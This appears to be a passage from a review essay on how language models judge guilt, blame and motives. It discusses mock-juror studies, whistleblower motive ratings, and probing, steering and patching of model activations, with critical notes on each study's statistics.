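On average, the models gave higher estimates of the probability of guilt than people did, but they gave guilty verdicts less than half as often. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, people convicted when they put the probability of guilt above about 60%, and the models only when they put it above a figure in the low 70s. The models' threshold is arguably closer to what "beyond reasonable doubt" requires. A researcher who compared only the average estimates would have expected the models to convict more often than people.

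The models also seem to have differed widely around the 21% average. Sun and colleagues' odds ratios imply that Claude almost never convicted, so the two OpenAI models must have convicted in roughly 30% of cases, although the paper reports that the choice of model had no significant effect on verdicts. Claude's estimates of guilt had a standard deviation of only 2.7 points, compared with 22 to 32 among people. Because it gave nearly the same estimate whatever the facts, its consistency is little evidence of good judgment.

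People and models both gave harsher verdicts to White defendants and to defendants with several accusers. The paper reports identical test statistics for the effects of race and delay on estimated guilt, apparently by mistake, so the verdicts are better evidence of the effect of race. But when GPT-4o and o1 judged two transcripts side by side that differed only in the defendant's race, neither showed a clear racial bias. The models may correct for race when it is the only difference, much as people judge two drunk drivers more similarly when they see both cases together.

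The number of accusers had by far the largest effect. An odds ratio of 18 implies that the models convicted in roughly 3% of cases with one accuser and 39% with five. Sun and colleagues treat this as a shared fallacy, and courts often exclude evidence of other offences because it can prejudice a jury. But similar accusations from five independent people are some evidence of guilt, so a juror would not obviously reason better by ignoring them entirely.

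The team also tried to explain the biases by asking each model nine questions before its verdict, such as how credible the defendant was and whether he was a typical sex offender. Some of the answers statistically accounted for part of the effects of race and accusers. But each model gave its answers and verdict in the same session, so the answers may only reflect the same leaning as the verdict.

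### What a defendant's statement changes

Cho-Ying Wu's *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested 20 newer models as jurors on a benchmark called JuryBench. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, 12 juror profiles and a courtroom statement for each defendant, and a practising lawyer checked the cases and statements. The models chose verdicts with and without the statements, and Wu scored each verdict's severity from 0 to 15.

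Most verdicts stayed the same, but 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average after the defendant spoke. Remorse could count against a defendant because some simulated jurors took it as an admission. In other cases, the statement persuaded a juror that the defendant had a good defence, such as protecting her family from retaliation.

The study includes a small human comparison. Twelve Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement:

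| Measure | People | 20 models, same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict unchanged | 70% | 62% to 89% |
| More severe verdict | 17% | 6% to 22% |
| Less severe verdict | 13% | 4% to 18% |
| Average change in severity | +0.29 | −0.50 to +0.92 |

People also became slightly harsher, and their most common reason was that remorse suggested guilt. This is evidence that models are not alone in reacting this way. However, 12 people are too few to represent juries, and similar totals don't show that people and models changed their judgments in the same cases.

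Simulated conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones, and most models were more lenient when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. The study's human data can't support these findings either, because nearly all the human participants placed themselves near the political centre. Wu could compare the patterns only with earlier research on juries.

Many charges in JuryBench differ in the state of mind they require, as murder and manslaughter often do. If a person and a model both choose manslaughter, they may still differ on whether the defendant knew the victim would die, but a severity score would count their answers as a perfect match.

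## Attributed motives and the model's internal activity

Two judges can agree about a person's character and still disagree about why the person acted. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Xiaoyan Wu and Jean-Claude Dreher looked for such disagreement with a story about a whistleblower. A physician, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. On a scale of 1 to 6, respondents rate Bauer on 16 character traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and on four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm or humiliate someone.

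Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues had already given the story to two groups of people. One group of 125 read it as something that had just happened on their own team, and another of 742 read it as something they had heard about later. Wu and Dreher gave both versions to five language models, which answered 200 times for each thing Bauer might do. Each time, they had the model answer as a person of a specified age, gender and student status.

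The models' average character ratings correlated strongly with people's, at 0.90 to 0.95 in the smaller sample and 0.75 to 0.94 in the larger one. But each correlation rests on only four averages, one for each version of what Bauer does. Two unrelated sets of four numbers, drawn from bell curves, would correlate at 0.90 or higher about one time in 20. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 in the smaller sample although it rated Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08), while people gave him 2.70 and 3.38.

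The motive ratings differed much more. This table shows how the average ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent, using the version that the smaller sample read:

| Who rated | Concern for others | Intent to harm | Self-interest | Duty | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.01 | +0.66 | −0.80 | +2.55 | +1.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 | −1.06 | +1.74 | +1.12 |
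| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 | −0.73 | +3.62 | +2.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 | −2.76 | +4.95 | +2.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.65 | +0.26 | −0.31 | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 | −3.07 | +3.93 | +2.61 |

People rated a whistleblower as much more dutiful than a silent colleague but no more concerned for others, while every model rated him as more concerned. People also rated his intent to harm higher than the models did, especially when he went to the newspaper. In that case, people's average was 3.68, and the models' averages ranged from 1.32 to 2.63.

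Rescaling the models' answers would not remove these differences. If a model's ratings are too high or too spread out, researchers can multiply them all by a positive number and add a constant. That can shrink GPT-4o's rise of 2.60 points in concern, but it can't remove the rise without making all the ratings identical. It also can't turn a fall into a rise, which three of the models would need for intent to harm.

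The smaller sample leaves some doubt about Llama-3.1-8B, because the 95% confidence interval for people's change in concern is −0.50 to 0.48, and its upper end is not far below Llama's 0.65. The larger sample removes most of that doubt, because people's ratings of concern fell by about 0.08 points while every model's rose by about 1.5 or more.

Wu and Dreher also examined how the attributed motives relate to character ratings. Among people, each extra point of intent to harm went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, after adjusting for the other motives. The link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. This result is less secure than the one about concern because many of the models' ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, which alone can weaken a statistical link. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave Bauer the maximum for duty every time he reported to the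 hospital or the authorities. The study also used only one story, and the analysis was not preregistered.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

The low ratings for intent to harm have at least two possible explanations. A model may only weakly represent Bauer as wanting to harm anyone. Or it may represent that intent but leave it out of the answer, perhaps because its training discouraged it from attributing malice to people who report fraud. Ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have started to examine what happens inside models before they answer.

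A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A linear probe is a formula that estimates from these numbers whether some property is present, such as an agent's intention. To build one, researchers collect texts that they know have or lack the property, record the activations, and find the weights that best separate the two groups:

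probability that the property is present = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

The h values are the activations, and the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, with fitted weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Researchers check the probe on texts they left out of the fitting.

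A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Activations also contain details irrelevant to a verdict, such as whether a character's name is Stephan. A probe can also succeed by detecting words that tend to accompany the property, in which case it hasn't detected an inference by the model.

Changing the activations is a better test of use. In steering, researchers add a chosen list of numbers, v, to the activations and see whether the answer changes:

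new activations = old activations + α × v

The number α sets the size of the push. In activation patching, researchers instead replace the activations at some point in the model with those from another run, or from another model with the same structure, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the answer changes, the altered activations can affect it. That doesn't prove they normally affect it in the same way, because a strong push may create a combination of activations that no real story would produce.

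### Weak signs of malice and extra virtue

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, applied these methods to the whistleblower story using Gemma 4 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. It showed the same general pattern as the five earlier models, rating the whistleblower higher than people did on concern for others and lower on self-interest and intent to harm.

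The short texts written to train the probes cover 70 everyday events, such as telling a landlord or a coach about something. Each event has four versions, which differ only in the sentence that gives the person's motive. Three volunteers, who each judged part of the set, agreed with the intended motive 98% of the time.

The team then gave Gemma the whistleblower story with one survey statement at a time, such as "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others". At the point where the model was about to answer, they took two measurements. One was the probe's reading for that motive. The other was the model's rating, calculated as the average of the numbers 1 to 6 weighted by how likely the model was to give each one. To compare the two, they put both on the same scale:

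score = (measurement − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the stated motive − average for the opposite motive)

The averages come from the everyday texts. Duty and intent to harm count as opposites, as do concern for others and self-interest. If the model rates intent to harm at 4 on average in texts that state it and at 1.5 in texts that state duty, a rating of 2 for Bauer gives a score of (2 − 1.5) / (4 − 1.5) = 0.2. A score well above the probe's reading would suggest that the model reports more of a motive than it represents, and a score well below would suggest that it reports less.

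The preregistered comparison covered the versions in which Bauer reports to the compliance department or the authorities:

| Motive | Compliance: probe | Compliance: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

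For self-interest and intent to harm, the model's ratings and the probe readings were both low and did not clearly differ. Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents little malice in the whistleblower and that its answers match this representation. For duty and concern, the ratings were clearly higher than the probe readings, so they conclude that the model's answers attribute more virtue to the whistleblower than it represents internally.

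Only Bauer's reading for duty is high. His readings for concern and self-interest are both near zero, so the low reading for concern doesn't mean that the model represents him as selfish.

### How far the checks support this

The team added sentences to the story to check that the probe's low readings for malice didn't simply reflect an inability to detect it. When a sentence stated outright that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, the probe's score for intent to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, and the rating also rose. A sentence that only gave Bauer a reason for a grudge raised the probe's score by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. Adding the irrelevant detail that he acted "on a Tuesday afternoon" made little difference. When a sentence denied that he wanted to harm Schmitt, the probe did not treat the denial as a sign that he did.

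The probe for self-interest did less well. When the team made Bauer and Schmitt rivals for a position, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe's score rose by only 0.03. The probe apparently failed to detect a motive that the model had inferred. A low reading for self-interest in the original story is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that motive.

The evidence against suppression of malice isn't conclusive either. The ratings of intent to harm were 0.12 and 0.15 below the probe's scores, as suppression predicts. Wu and Shi treat these differences as compatible with zero because the 95% intervals run from −0.12 to 0.06 and from −0.15 to 0.06. But each estimate equals the lower limit of its interval, which is odd and makes the intervals hard to trust. On the six-point scale, the differences would be roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points. That is sizeable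 compared with the gap between the model and people on this motive, which the model rated 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did across the four versions.

The model's ratings support the finding about duty independently of the probe. It rated duty higher for Bauer than for people in the everyday texts whose motive was explicitly duty. But reporting insurance fraud may be a clearer case of duty than telling a landlord about a neighbour. The probes were trained on stated motives, so they could also miss a judgement about duty that the model draws from the act itself.

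The probes' training may also explain part of the excess for concern. Each everyday text states a single motive, and the concern probe was trained to separate texts about concern from all the others, including those about duty. But survey respondents can agree that Bauer both acted from duty and wanted to help. This difference between the probes and the survey is unlikely to explain all of the excess, which remained when Wu and Shi moved the zero point of the scale, including once to the average of the other three motives.

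### Motives in the model's own words

Survey questions suggest motives that respondents might not have thought of. Brotzeller and colleagues had also asked 201 people to explain in their own words why an insurance employee, named Stephan or Stephanie, had reported colleagues for misleading customers or kept quiet. Wu and Shi gave Gemma the same story and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then sorted the human and model answers by motive without being told which were which.

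| Share of answers that mention a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues | Across the four versions |
|---|---|
| People | 8.5% to 16.3% |
| Gemma | 0% to 1% |
| Gemma, with a sentence about moving an armchair | 0% to 7% |
| Gemma, with a sentence giving Stephan a grudge | 55% to 93% |

The model can evidently attribute malice, but it rarely does unless the story gives a reason for it. People seem to need less prompting. People weren't tested on the version with the grudge, so it isn't clear whether the model's 55% to 93% is a human-like response or an overreaction.

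The free answers fit the other half of Wu and Shi's title, the model's surplus of virtue, less well, so that surplus depends on how researchers ask the question. When Stephan reported to his company or the authorities, 72% to 74% of people mentioned duty, but only 35% of Gemma's answers did. Gemma mentioned concern for others more often than people did when he reported internally (87% against 49%), but less often when he went to the authorities (19% against 54%).

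These percentages are also unstable. The sentence about the armchair should not have affected any motive, yet it raised mentions of duty from 35% to 72% when Stephan reported internally and cut them from 35% to 9% when he went to the authorities. The grudge increased mentions of malice by far more than the armchair sentence changed them, so that result is more reliable than the comparisons of duty and concern.

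### Steering the ratings towards people's

Wu and Shi then steered the model at layer 33 of 48. For each motive, they took the average activations for the everyday texts that stated it, subtracted the average for texts that stated the opposite, and added the difference, multiplied by a factor α, just before the model answered. They raised the two malevolent motives and lowered the two benevolent ones, looking for the size of α that brought the average rating to the human level.

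| Motive | Gap from people before | Push needed | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | +0.37 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Concern for others | +0.53 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Self-interest | −0.89 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Intent to harm | −0.70 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Three of the ratings changed smoothly as the push grew, but the duty rating hardly moved until α reached 0.8, then fell steeply. Wu and Shi take this as further evidence that the excess in duty ratings has a different source from the shortfall in malice ratings.

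No single push made the model's ratings resemble people's overall. Pushing up intent to harm also brought self-interest almost to the human level, but it raised concern from 0.53 to 0.78 above people's ratings. The push that corrected duty lowered concern to 0.81 below people's ratings. Even when a push matched the human average, the ratings could still differ in individual versions of the story. With self-interest pushed to the human average, for example, the model's rating of it was still 0.77 too low in the version where Bauer went to the authorities.

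The directions that worked also differed from the ones the probes had learned. Moderate pushes along the probe's direction barely changed the ratings of intent to harm, and very large ones left the model unable to answer with a number. Random pushes of the same size as the successful ones also left it unable to do so, which suggests that the successful pushes didn't work just by disturbing the model. The directions that best detect a motive are evidently not always the ones that best change the answer, which is a good reason to test probes and steering directions separately.

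Wu and Shi argue that the two biases need different remedies, because adjusting a model's answers to fit human data could correct an excess that arises in the answer but not a weak internal signal. This seems too strict, since an adjustment could raise the average rating of malice whatever made it too low. If a model had no information about which agents people would suspect, the adjustment could not identify them. But Gemma has some of this information, since it rated intent to harm highest when Bauer went to the newspaper, as people did.

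### Looking for intention, obligation and control

The whistleblower studies cover motives in one or two stories. The second half of *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, the benchmark of responsibility and blame, looks for the attribution variables across hundreds of stories. Zhaoxin Yu and colleagues trained probes for intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, control and obligation in five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

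The models reasoned step by step, and the probes read the activations just before each model gave its verdict. For the stories it built from templates, the team trained each probe on seven types of event, such as traffic accidents and food allergies, and tested it on an eighth. A probe that had only learned to recognise familiar plots should fail this test. The score was the average of the probe's accuracy when the variable was present and its accuracy when the variable was absent, so guessing would score 50%.

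Intention and obligation were the easiest to read, with scores close to 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models. Foreknowledge was harder, especially in the two smallest models, and the results for voluntariness and control varied by model. Scores generally rose from the early to the middle layers.

Yu and colleagues compared the probes with two main controls. When they shuffled the training labels, the scores fell to about 50%, so the probes depended on a real link between the activations and the variables. The other control predicted each variable from short sequences of letters in the story, without using the model. The probes beat it in most layers of the three larger models but less consistently in the two smallest, where they may have detected little beyond the wording. Obligation may also be easy to detect partly because it often goes with a role. In the templates, the relationship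 determines whether a parent, supervisor or superior has a duty to prevent harm.

To find out whether the variables affect verdicts, the team steered the models along the probes' directions, after removing the part that each direction shared with the others. The theories predict that strengthening any of the five variables should raise responsibility or blame and that weakening it should lower them. The test worked like this:

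1. Take the model's original verdict: "no", "low", "medium" or "high".
2. Push the activations up if the verdict was "no", down if it was "high", and in each direction separately otherwise.
3. Count the question as a success only if every push moves the verdict the predicted way. An unchanged verdict is a failure.
4. Repeat the comparison against a push of the same size in a random direction, and against one from a probe with shuffled labels.
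5. Pass the variable only if clearly more than half of the questions succeed in all three comparisons (p < 0.01 in each).

Out of 100 questions, at least 63 would have to succeed in every comparison. Five models, five variables and two kinds of verdict make 50 tests at each depth. The models passed six tests at 20% of the way through the layers, 33 at 60%, and nine at the final layer.

Intention and obligation were again the most consistent, passing the test in all five models for both responsibility and blame at 60% and 80% depth. Control passed least often, and only in isolated layers. Foreknowledge affected both verdicts in the two Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. This is surprising because foreknowledge should matter at least as much for blame. However, the test is strict, and failing it doesn't show that the model doesn't use a variable.

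The controls show that not every large disturbance has the same effect, but a probe for intention could still partly detect an upcoming harsh verdict. Just before a model answers, its activations presumably also contain the verdict it is about to give, and agents who act intentionally tend to get harsher verdicts. If the probe does partly detect harshness, pushing along its direction could change the verdict without acting on the model's representation of intention. Removing what the five probes share should reduce this problem, since a sign of harshness would probably be common to several of them, but it may not eliminate it.

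A further experiment applied the probes and pushes at the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason. The probes could already detect the variables, with an average score of 73.8%, compared with 71.1% just before the verdict, so they were not simply detecting a finished decision. But pushes at this earlier point changed the final verdict much less consistently, and mostly in the Llama models.

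The two smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both passed the tests for intention and obligation, but their rankings of who deserved more blame had average correlations of only 0.009 and 0.046 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.512 for Qwen3-4B. A model can apparently pass these tests, and contain a direction that behaves like intention, while its judgments of blame are almost unrelated to people's. It may combine the variables badly, or fail to work out who in the story did what.

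### Where the chairman effect arises

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* uses patching to study the Knobe effect from the chairman story. Bianca Raimondi and colleagues gave models 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally the agent had brought about the side effect.

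The team compared each model before and after fine-tuning. The gap is the average rating for harm minus the average rating for help:

| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier experiment, 22 people judged 20 of the stories, and their gap was 3.15. The smallest Gemma model came closest to this, and the largest had nearly twice the human gap.

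Fine-tuning clearly contributes to the Knobe effect, but it may not have taught the models a new moral attitude. Models trained only to predict text are often bad at answering a question with a number. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 4 12B's ratings in Wu and Shi's study differed by only about half a point between texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite, compared with more than two points after fine-tuning. Wu and Shi therefore judged their comparison of the two versions uninformative. Some of the increase in the Knobe effect could likewise come from the models learning to use a rating scale to express a distinction they already made.

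Raimondi and colleagues subtracted the average activations for helpful stories from those for harmful ones to find where the Knobe effect arises. The differences were small in all layers before fine-tuning and largest in the middle and later layers afterwards. The subtraction doesn't isolate the effect, because stories about killing babies differ from stories about helping them in many ways besides how intentional the result seems.

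Patching gives more direct evidence. The team ran a story through the original model up to a chosen layer, put those activations into the fine-tuned model, and let its remaining layers produce the answer. They repeated this for every layer of the three main models. At the best layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

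Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning puts the bias in a small set of layers. The patching doesn't quite show this, because it replaces everything the model has calculated up to the chosen layer. A patch at layer 20 in effect swaps the first 20 fine-tuned layers for the original ones. If the gap disappears, it depended on something in those layers, but that something could be spread across all 20. A patch near the end leaves little of the fine-tuned model in place, so a small gap there is expected, because the original model had hardly any gap.

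The figures are also the lowest found at any layer, which makes the result look cleaner than an average would. A gap of zero could also mean that the patched model had stopped distinguishing between the stories, for example by giving each one a 5.

The patch seems to undo more than the Knobe effect. The average loss on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning was between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points, which Raimondi and colleagues describe as minor. But Mistral-7B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, about three quarters of the way back to its score before fine-tuning. Combined gains on two of the other tests nearly offset this drop in the model's average.

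Removing the effect by patching makes a model with a gap of 1.60 worse at predicting how people use the word "intentionally", although a smaller correction might help Gemma-2-27B.

### From small open models to larger ones

All three studies of activations used models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, because this work requires access to a model's weights. The leading models of 2026 are closed, so outside researchers usually see only their answers.

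In October 2026, Wu and Shi gave the whistleblower survey to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Bauer reported the fraud, all four models rated him higher than people did for concern for others (by 0.59 to 1.59 points), and lower for self-interest (by 0.10 to 1.46) and intent to harm (by 0.08 to 1.71). Their ratings of duty were within 0.4 points of people's unless he went to the newspaper, when they were 0.47 to 1.21 points higher than people's. Including Gemma and the five models that Wu and Dreher tested, ten models have now attributed more charitable motives to a whistleblower than people do.

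This is good evidence that the pattern in the ratings is widespread, at least for this story, but hardly any evidence that the Claude models produce it the way Gemma does. Gemma's internal activity was examined because the same ratings could come from a weak internal signal or from suppression, and either could also explain Claude's ratings. The smallest differences from human ratings are also only 0.08 and 0.10 points, so there may be little to explain in some of the models.

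Raimondi and colleagues found a Knobe effect after fine-tuning at every model size they tested, which makes it more likely that fine-tuning is also followed by the effect in larger models. But the effect grew stronger with size in the Gemma models and not in the two Llama models, so a trend in one family is a poor guide to another. In the benchmark, larger open models agreed more with the experts, and the probes outperformed predictions from the stories' wording more consistently in the three larger models than in the two smallest. Larger models may therefore represent the attribution variables more clearly, but the models compared also differ in training.

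Models that reason before answering are also harder to probe. Gemma answered the whistleblower survey with a single number, without written reasoning, so one set of activations came just before the whole answer. A leading model may write thousands of tokens before its verdict, and could raise, reject and reconsider a motive along the way. Even in the small models that Yu and colleagues tested, pushing a variable before the reasoning began affected the verdict much less reliably than pushing it at the end. A probe that reads one position in a longer chain of reasoning could easily miss the point where the model reaches its conclusion about the agent's intention.
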